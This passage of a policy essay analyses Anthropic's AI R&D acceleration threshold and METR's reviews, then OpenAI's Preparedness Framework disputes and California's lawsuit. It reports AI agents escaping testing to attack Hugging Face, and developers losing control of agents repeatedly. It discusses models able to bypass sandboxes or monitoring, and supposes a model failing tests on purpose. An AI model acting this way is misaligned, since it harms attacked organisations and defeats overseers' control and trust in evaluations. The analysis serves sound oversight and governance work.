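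- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in AI's aggregate capabilities.
- The new rate must be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest extended rate it has observed without such help. "Extended" means over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that the doubling comes substantially from automating research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more computing or higher general productivity.
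- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

A footnote defines doubling as two years of baseline progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing and its algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81, so the developer has to reach about 81× in a single year. Growth of 18×, twice the usual factor, would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace. If computing still grows threefold, reaching 81× requires algorithms to improve 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one.

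The three-generation rule stops a short burst from becoming the baseline. On Anthropic's capability index, Sonnet 3.7 scored 7 points more than Sonnet 3.6 after about four months, a yearly pace of 21 points. Sonnet 3.6 had gained only 3 points in the four months before that, so the pace over both steps was 15 points a year. Measured over both steps, a doubled pace would be 30 points a year instead of 42. But the policy doesn't define a generation, and these three models could count as three generations or as one.

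Anthropic revised the baselines in version 3.4 to address a case raised in discussion. Suppose the fastest pace before AI helped much was 15 points a year, and progress would by now have slowed to 8 without AI because the easy ideas had run out. If AI raises it to 17, progress is more than twice as fast as it would be without AI but only slightly faster than the earlier peak. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because such a trend might continue without accelerating. The exclusion suits a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but it means AI could be responsible for half of all progress without triggering the acceleration test.

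Only one part of the test contains an exact figure, and somebody still has to choose what to measure. The standard for attributing the doubling to AI is low, since the attribution only has to be plausible. The policy sets no standard of proof for the doubling itself and doesn't say how far into the future an expectation may extend.

### Faster progress or faster researchers

Version 3 originally described the acceleration as enough to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI's capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In April 2026, Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1. It described the update as minor in its announcement but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold in the changelog.

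The choice of meaning made a large difference. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output. He assumed the new code was as good and concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed. If he was right, Anthropic had crossed the threshold on the productivity reading by that summer.

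Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the two readings differ so much. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as algorithms, and AI tools don't directly increase computing power. Doubling the pace of overall progress through software alone therefore requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the labour, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, so Cotra tentatively estimates that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast.

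In the same model, doubling productivity would make algorithms improve 1.41 times as fast. If algorithms and computing normally contribute equally, as in the policy's example, overall progress would be only about 21% faster. Anthropic was right to prefer the stricter reading for a threshold about runaway improvement, but the original drafters could have exposed the problem by working through one numerical example.

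### Who makes the decision

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about a model | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| How to interpret and apply the policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Whether to approve a report that relies heavily on the risks rivals already create | Those two, with explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
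| Which outsiders review a report | Anthropic, after consulting the board and with the Trust's approval |
| Whether to hold a review that the policy doesn't require | Anthropic, or the Trust on its own initiative |
| Whether to change the policy | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer, after consulting the Trust |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees separate from the board. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy, is Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, so he presumably has a large financial interest in the company the policy restrains.

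The policy's rules for outside reviewers are stricter. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people who do the work can have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also can't have a close personal relationship with anyone there. Anthropic also tries to avoid reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies.

The weakness is that whether a full review is compulsory depends partly on Anthropic's own judgment. The company must commission one only if a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses the AI R&D threshold. If it wrongly concludes that no model does, the review most likely to catch the mistake is not required. In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to request a review, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not used that power for the August report.

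### What the staff survey showed

METR had already examined Anthropic's reasoning once. The company's first risk report under version 3, in February, concluded that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Part of its evidence was a survey of employees who used Opus 4.6.

In its review, published in May, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way. Too few people had answered, the response options were too coarse, and the framing could have affected the answers. METR had also found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to questions like these are hard to get. When Anthropic summarized the results, it had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument left out the danger of AI substantially speeding up research before it could automate all of it.

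METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests had found Opus 4.6 incapable of automating research in key domains and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the original report's evidence. A reviewer who checks only whether the company got the right answer would have missed the problem, and the same method could give a wrong answer for a stronger model.

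### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report described Anthropic's position as of 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect. In the public version, the company acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". It found that it had not crossed the threshold, but was less confident of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE.

METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative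 than "less than two".

METR's criticism seems fair. The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the difference was far too small to measure. In the policy's worked example, a pace of 1.97 multiplies effective compute by about 76 in a year, compared with 81 at a pace of 2. A reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined a figure of 1.3 and had no reason to think the company was almost at its threshold.

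The report's other measures gave conflicting estimates of how quickly models were improving. Mowshowitz describes Model 2, an internal system that Anthropic did not plan to release. It scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. On the general capability index it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. He suspects Anthropic had built it for research and had not given it many general skills. If so, an index of general skills could miss the kind of progress this threshold was meant to detect.

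In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calls this an early-warning threshold, which means it should be triggered before the danger arrives. A false trigger leads to some extra precautions, while a missed one loses the time that the warning was meant to provide. Anthropic could have written that the threshold is crossed when a doubling is plausible, as it did for the cause of the doubling. Under that wording, both the company's private report and METR's review would have counted as findings that the threshold had been crossed.

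The July amendment narrowed the threshold a week before the date that the August report covered. The timing invites suspicion, but there is no evidence that the amendment changed the answer. It excluded the case where progress had not sped up much by historical standards, and Anthropic's estimate of the speedup was already near two. A company that amends a threshold when it is close to crossing it could avoid this suspicion by applying both the old and new wording in its next report and publishing both results.

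### METR's October estimate

From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR unreleased benchmark scores, training data and staffing figures, and about 15 employees gave interviews. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

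Most of the public evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the main results, as does Brinsa. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the earlier estimates from the documents that Anthropic publishes with new models. The last column converts each pace into one year's growth in effective compute, using the policy's example of ninefold growth in a normal year.

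| Source of the estimate | Pace compared with before | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's calculation from the August report | 1.97 | 76× |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, late September | At least 1.5 | At least 27× |
| Claude Haiku system card | About 1.7 | About 42× |
| METR's main analysis | About 1.9 | About 65× |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 | 22× |
| METR, under different benchmark assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 | 11× to 585× |

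The confidence interval for the main analysis ran from 1.5 to 2.8. If it is a 95% interval, there is a roughly 40% chance that the true figure was above two. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The last row shows that assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks matter at least as much, and METR thought that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Further analysis of the index could not have settled whether the figure was above two.

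METR also used the average pace over about nineteen months as its baseline, while the policy requires Anthropic to use its fastest extended pace. Brinsa mentions that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. If the fastest three generations had improved 20% faster than the average, METR's 1.9 would fall to about 1.6 under the policy. The measured acceleration could also be too low, because AI may already have been helping with research before October 2025, which would have raised the baseline.

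The cause was easier to decide, because the policy requires only that the acceleration be "substantially attributable" to AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace was 1.9 times the baseline, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, which easily meets the policy's standard. If the policy had instead required AI's contribution alone to double the pace, the overall pace would have had to reach 2.25 times the baseline at the same 80% share.

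Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls answered with emoji, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure is close to Cotra's estimate of the speed-up researchers would need for overall progress to double, but given METR's criticism of the February survey, it would be odd to put much weight on these polls.

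### What outsiders could check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

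The explanation is plausible and not only commercial. If the danger is that AI research goes too fast, publishing a guide to speeding it up would do harm. But the redactions removed METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, so although readers can examine the index, they largely have to take METR's word for the cause. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz, who would have liked fewer redactions, suggests that Congress should demand the full report.

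METR's working terms have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of the August report, relied on the internal report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic didn't, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. For the later assessment, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. An outside judge who can't publish the evidence should at least have the right to disclose this, so that readers can tell a weak argument from one with material removed.

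### Observed or expected

In early November Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In its registration statement, which American companies file with the securities regulator before such a sale, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the redacted evidence, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

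On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Cotra and Anthropic therefore reached the same result using different parts of "observe or expect". Cotra relied on observation, which requires a measurement, and the measurements ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. She treated METR's overall judgement of "about twice" as sufficient, which is reasonable for an early warning, though a stricter reader could object that METR used a different baseline and that its main figure was 1.9. Anthropic avoided that objection by relying on its expectation. With estimates near two and no sign that progress was about to slow, a company could expect a doubling without proving that one had already happened.

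The word "expect" was useful because it allowed the trigger to be met before the data were conclusive. It also makes the August finding harder to defend, because by then Anthropic had a central estimate just below two and was developing stronger models. The public version reported that the speed-up had not reached two, but the policy also required Anthropic to determine whether it expected to reach two soon.

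Anthropic could have replied that informed people disagreed about the future. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Since the policy gives no date or probability, the company could meet the criterion whether it expected progress to double within three months or within three years. If the policy had said "expects, with a probability of at least 50%, to observe within six months", the company would have had to commit to a forecast in August that others could check in February.

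Anthropic announced its determination in a securities filing, which may also have mattered. A company that misleads investors in such a filing can face legal penalties, which don't normally apply to misreading its own voluntary policy, so Anthropic had a reason not to understate how close it was to the threshold. The announcement is also evidence against the view that the company would always move a threshold to avoid crossing it, since Anthropic declared the crossing under wording it had been free to change.

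### What came due

For models at this threshold, Anthropic's plan consists mainly of ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development that AI systems check for threats, systematic alignment tests of its models, and stronger internal attempts to break its own safeguards. The determination did not oblige the company to stop training or withdraw a model. Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April. Starting early was prudent, but it meant that crossing the threshold changed less than it would have if the company had waited for the trigger.

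The policy's recommendations for the industry are much stricter. Under them, developers would need to make a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most capable states could not steal a model and cause a catastrophe with it, and that no employee, including the chief executive, could misuse it. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these recommendations on its own.

Anthropic does promise to delay development in two situations, but both depend on its rivals. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, Anthropic would wait until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic would have to match them. Neither promise would apply if several developers were close together and at least one was likely to be unable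 to make the argument. The policy would still allow Anthropic to pause.

The compulsory outside review should be the most definite new duty, but the wording leaves a gap. The acceleration test measures a whole company's pace of progress, while the duty to commission a review applies to a report that covers a highly capable model. Anthropic based its determination on models it had yet to build. A lawyer could argue that no existing model is highly capable, so the next report needs no review, even though the threshold is written as the definition of such models. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, so the next one is due by February 2027.

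## When outsiders read a safety policy differently: the OpenAI disputes

OpenAI's critics have argued about what its policy means, whereas Anthropic's argued mainly about whether its measurements showed a doubling. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, these thresholds "map to specific operational commitments". Twice in 2026, outsiders accused the company of crossing a threshold without doing what it had promised.

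### One row of a table

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The framework sets out the consequences in one row of a table.

| Column | What the row contains |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks or the discovery and use of software flaws |
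| Associated risk | More attacks. Also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to bypass OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk |
| Safeguards | Protection against misalignment, at a High standard described in an appendix, "for large-scale internal deployment", plus tighter security, protection against misuse and work on cyberdefence |

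A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them. Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a cyberattack, without a person directing it.

Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI had already addressed the point in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Its "intended meaning" was that a High cyber rating calls for these safeguards only when the model also has long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex did.

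OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact. It conceded in the system card that this would not be enough for the safeguards report the framework describes. Its defence therefore depended on the duty not applying.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

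### What each reading gives

The safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy, though it does state other conditions. It requires protection against misuse for "external deployment" and protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". A reader who follows the text would conclude that autonomy isn't a further condition, because OpenAI would have listed it there. The same wording shows that the Midas Project's charge was slightly off, since the duty to protect against misalignment begins when OpenAI's own staff use a model on a large scale, which may happen well before a release.

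The risk column gives the purpose. A model that is good at hacking could disable the systems meant to contain it, but only if it can act alone for some time. A hacking tool that needs a person at every step poses much less of that danger. This supports OpenAI's view that autonomy matters.

A reviewer had also noted the ambiguity before February, so OpenAI didn't invent it then. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review from 2025, concluded that a High cyber rating would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, but added in a footnote that they might also require long-range autonomy. The reviewer was unlikely to be favouring OpenAI, having called it "very untrustworthy on AI safety".

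But even on its own reading of the policy, OpenAI had to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and it admitted that it had no robust test for this. It relied on staff judgement and on proxies such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. It had been more cautious about hacking ability, rating the model High because it could not rule that level out. If OpenAI had put the chance of each ability at 20%, it would have treated the model as High in hacking but as lacking autonomy. Mowshowitz argues in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that OpenAI should have applied the same caution to both.

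The two abilities also overlap. One way for a model to reach High is to automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and a model that can do this comes close to meeting the definition of long-range autonomy. OpenAI also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate such attacks. The model completed 12 of OpenAI's 15 simulated attacks at least once in 16 attempts, and US government testers saw it make progress over tens of hours. However, it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in one test by the security firm Irregular.

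An appendix to the framework offers a way to deal with this uncertainty by listing five claims that can satisfy the misalignment standard. One is that the model lacks autonomous capability, as shown by tests of long-range autonomy. On the textual reading, OpenAI had to prove that the model lacked autonomy or add safeguards, while on its own reading it had no such obligation unless the model had autonomy. The readings differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof when the model's autonomy is uncertain, much as with Europe's 10^25 presumption.

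The appendix also counts against OpenAI's interpretation. If the duty arose only for models with long-range autonomy, no developer could meet it by showing that a model lacked that ability, and including that claim in the appendix would serve no purpose. Policies often contain redundant passages, and this appendix is only illustrative, but the Midas Project still had the stronger argument, even without the rule that resolves doubts against a policy's author.

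Nobody with authority over both sides decided the question. Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group assesses models, and OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, though the board can reverse it. Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project points out that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model ships (Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*).

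### "Critical" and the promise to halt

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and rated High, and on a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model. Several experts suggested that the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to stop development (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*).

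The framework gives two alternative tests for Critical cyber capability:

- **Exploits:** the model can develop "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many" critical, well-defended systems in real use, with no person involved. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.
- **Attacks:** the model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a general goal.

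Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading covered the July models, but he acknowledged that "all severity levels" left room for dispute. A literal reader could add that one company is not "many" systems. Both objections apply only to the exploits test, and the framework joins the two tests with "OR", so meeting either is enough. The attacks test fits the facts better, because the agents worked for days without a person directing them. The framework doesn't define "novel" or "hardened", so it is still unclear whether the agents' strategy was the first and their target the second.

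Reading the rule by its purpose favours the critics more clearly. OpenAI requires safeguards during development at this level because a model can be dangerous before anyone releases it. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, and the damage in July was far below that. But the threshold concerns what a model can do, and an unreleased model attacking a real company is close to the situation the rule was meant to prevent.

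OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models met the definition. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. In August, OpenAI stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. OpenAI never accepted the critics' reading, since it later gave its first Critical rating to a model that had played no part in the attack.

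Johnston had a stronger argument based on OpenAI's position in February, which was that a High cyber rating required misalignment safeguards only in a model with long-range autonomy. By July OpenAI had models that seemed to have both the rating and the autonomy, so the safeguards were required even on its own interpretation. OpenAI could answer that a test run isn't a "large-scale internal deployment", which the framework doesn't define. That answer would expose a serious gap in the policy, because the models escaped during testing. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools.

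### What OpenAI halted

Astra, which OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra, did receive a Critical rating. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused work on Astra that didn't yet meet new security requirements and let other work continue.

OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, while smaller runs went ahead. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release.

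Whether this kept the promise to "halt further development" depends on when the halt was supposed to end. Under the framework, it lasts until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which a company can do quickly. OpenAI announced stricter controls on the day it announced that Astra might be Critical, so it could argue that the halt ended almost immediately. But other passages in the framework require the safeguards themselves to be sufficient during development.

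OpenAI hadn't said in advance what a Critical standard would contain. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewriting was still under way. The company therefore chose the standard already knowing how much each version would delay Astra. There is no sign that it chose a trivial one, and OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. A reader who focuses on the policy's purpose might well accept the partial pause if the controls worked, while a literal reader would object that development never fully stopped.

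Outside evidence for the rating came three months after OpenAI gave it. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. GPT-6.2 Astra is a later version that OpenAI also rates Critical. Both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. The network was hardened and had no planted vulnerabilities, and both models did original security research. The results fit the attacks test closely, and the institute concluded that they support the Critical rating for both models.

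The conditions were easier than in a real attack in some respects. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards, but that doesn't weaken the result, because the framework measures what a model can do when it rarely refuses.

GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the same network, which supports OpenAI's decision to rate it only High. This result does not settle the July dispute, because the attack in that dispute also involved the stronger unreleased model and hundreds of agents working together.

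### How a published policy becomes a legal duty

OpenAI's promise to halt was voluntary, but since January 2026 California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, at least for models above the law's compute threshold. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. In February, the Midas Project therefore accused OpenAI of breaking the law as well as its promise. OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident in its compliance, and the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

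SB 53 leaves most of a framework's content to the company. As Johnston put it, a developer can adopt a plan of its choice and change it as needed, so long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. OpenAI could apparently have rewritten the disputed row before its staff used GPT-5.3-Codex widely. Instead, it explained what it meant by the row only on the day of the release, and so ran an avoidable legal risk.

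This arrangement may reward vague drafting. Suppose SB 53 covered Calder. Under the 20-flaw promise, Calder would break the law the first time it skipped an edit after the trigger. If it had promised "appropriate review" instead, it could skip the same edit and probably face no penalty. Mowshowitz similarly complains that, in the February dispute, the law would punish OpenAI for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them.

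Gallagher cites Anthropic as a company that separated its detailed promises from its legal ones. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. The framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary.

Precise promises don't guarantee good behaviour. xAI pledged not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model for coding. A later model scored 49%, just under the limit. Because the limit was a number, anyone could see that the coding model had exceeded it. Google had made a vaguer promise, to run new safety evaluations after a "material increase in performance". When an updated version of one of its models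 scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, Google at first replied that its existing evaluations still applied.

The policy analyst Dean Ball thinks SB 53's flexibility is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write them, but doesn't want the companies to write them either. She points to American accounting, where a specialist non-profit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it.

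Courts could remove part of the reward by resolving doubts against the company that wrote the policy. That would help with a disputed condition like long-range autonomy, but it would help less with terms like the framework's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, which plainly leave the judgement to the company.

The penalties are also small. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, and Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at about $730 billion. Mowshowitz says he wouldn't delay a release by even a day to avoid such fines. A developer would probably worry more about bad press for breaking a safety law, but vague wording protects it from that too.

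### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers business practices that break other statutes, so the state could still rely on SB 53.

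The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that the company told the public its tests were strictly controlled while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped, violated its internal policies, and obstructed the investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

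With these claims, the state can avoid much of the argument over the framework's wording. To show that OpenAI misled people, it can rely on what the public would have understood from the company's assurances, so a private "intended meaning" is a weak defence. To show a public nuisance, it doesn't have to prove that any model was Critical. A court is also independent of OpenAI and can order it to produce documents, which no outside critic could do in February or July. But the state filed its case four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years, by which time OpenAI will probably have replaced every model involved.

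### Safety cases and who decides

In November OpenAI also changed how it approves models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) introduces safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Under the 2025 framework, most duties begin only after someone finds that a model has crossed a threshold. With a safety case, the people who want to move a model forward must first argue that doing so is safe enough.

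This would have changed the February dispute because OpenAI would have needed an argument for GPT-5.3-Codex before its staff used the model, whatever the table meant. The lack of a good test for autonomy would have weakened that argument instead of being a reason to think that no duty had arisen. A review before staff use might still come too late to prevent an incident like the one in July, when the agents escaped during testing, unless OpenAI also requires a safety case for research.

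A safety case alone leaves the decision with the company. Somebody still has to judge whether the argument is good enough, and under the 2025 framework the chief executive makes the final decision, subject to the board. Outsiders may also find a breach harder to prove. In February the Midas Project could point to a sentence in a public table, but to challenge a safety case it would have to show that the argument was weak, which is possible only if OpenAI publishes enough of the argument.

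## Drafting a combined criterion: a worked example

OpenAI explained what one row of its framework meant only on the day it released the model in question. Calder can still explain its promise earlier than that. Suppose it puts the promise into a contract with Marlow, a hospital group that uses Calder's models to run its records. The contract covers tests from 2027 through 2031. Calder and Marlow have to choose the test score, a judge or a combination of the two as the criterion, and then write the clause.

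### Choosing the method

A simple model with illustrative figures shows what the choice of criterion depends on. Each year there is an 8% chance that the number stops measuring what it was meant to measure, and from then on the answer based on it is wrong. A judge working alone is wrong 15% of the time, no matter how many years have passed. Under the combined criterion, a judge reviews the answers based on the number, corrects 70% of the wrong ones and wrongly changes 5% of the right ones.

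After t years, the chance that the number is wrong is

E = 1 − 0.92^t.

The combined criterion fails when the judge leaves an error in place or spoils a right answer, so its error rate is

0.30 × E + 0.05 × (1 − E) = 0.05 + 0.25 × E.

The last two columns of the table show the results if the judge also gets worse, with two percentage points added each year to the judge's own error rate, to the share of the number's errors that the judge fails to correct, and to the share of right answers that the judge changes to wrong ones.

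| Years | Number | Judge | Combined | Worsening judge | Combined, worsening judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1% | 15% | 6.0% | 16% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 8.0% | 15% | 7.0% | 17% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 15% | 8.8% | 19% | 12.8% |
| 5 | 34.1% | 15% | 13.5% | 25% | 23.5% |
| 6 | 39.4% | 15% | 14.8% | 27% | 26.8% |
| 10 | 56.6% | 15% | 19.1% | 35% | 39.1% |

With a steady judge, the number and the combined criterion are equally reliable when E = 0.05 + 0.25 × E, which gives E = 6.7%. E reaches that level after about ten months. Before then the number alone is most reliable, because the judge has few errors to correct and can still overturn right answers. The combined criterion and the judge alone are equally reliable when 0.05 + 0.25 × E = 0.15, which gives E = 40%, just over six years in. After that the judge does better alone, because a judge who starts from a wrong number overturns it only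 70% of the time but would have reached the right answer 85% of the time without it.

If the judge gets worse, the number stays best for about 15 months instead of ten. The six-year crossover doesn't change because the decline adds the same amount to both methods that use the judge.

At five years the combined criterion beats a steady judge by only 1.5 points, so the comparison depends heavily on the 8%. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that 29 of 60 benchmarks were saturated, including 42.9% of those less than two years old. Even if all of these newer benchmarks were a full two years old, the saturation rate would be about 24% a year. At that rate, the lone judge would overtake the combined criterion in under two years.

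Saturation isn't quite the same failure, since a trigger set in the middle of the scale may already have fired by then. Also, only 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old were saturated, which implies a rate below 15% a year. Still, 8% looks optimistic for a benchmark picked at random. Akhtar and colleagues found that larger tests held up better and that keeping the questions private made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. Calder might gain more from adding programs to its test than from keeping the existing 100 private.

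A smaller check gives a figure closer to 8%. Epoch AI reviewed a survey that asked eleven questions about AI in 2025. One had no answer at the end of the year because OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks it rated. Two others had answers based on imperfect data. One score covered only five of a benchmark's seven tasks, and Epoch AI revised another from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review.

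The judge's 15% is also a guess. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), an expert checked 100 answers from an AI system that settles forecasting questions and found four mistakes. Those questions ran for a few months and had passed strict filters for clarity. It is much harder to decide whether a model can "reliably" hide flaws.

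### When a missed trigger costs ten times as much

Suppose a missed trigger does ten times the harm of a false one. This changes the ranking only if the methods make different mixes of errors. Calder trains the models it tests, and a model might fail the test on purpose, so perhaps 80% of the number's errors are missed triggers. Suppose the judge's errors, including the spoiled answers, are split evenly between missed and false triggers.

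If a false trigger counts as one unit of harm, the number's average error causes 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1, or 8.2 units, and the judge's causes 5.5. At five years the expected harm is 2.80 units for the number, 1.02 for the combined criterion and 0.83 for the judge alone. The judge alone now becomes the best choice after about three and a half years.

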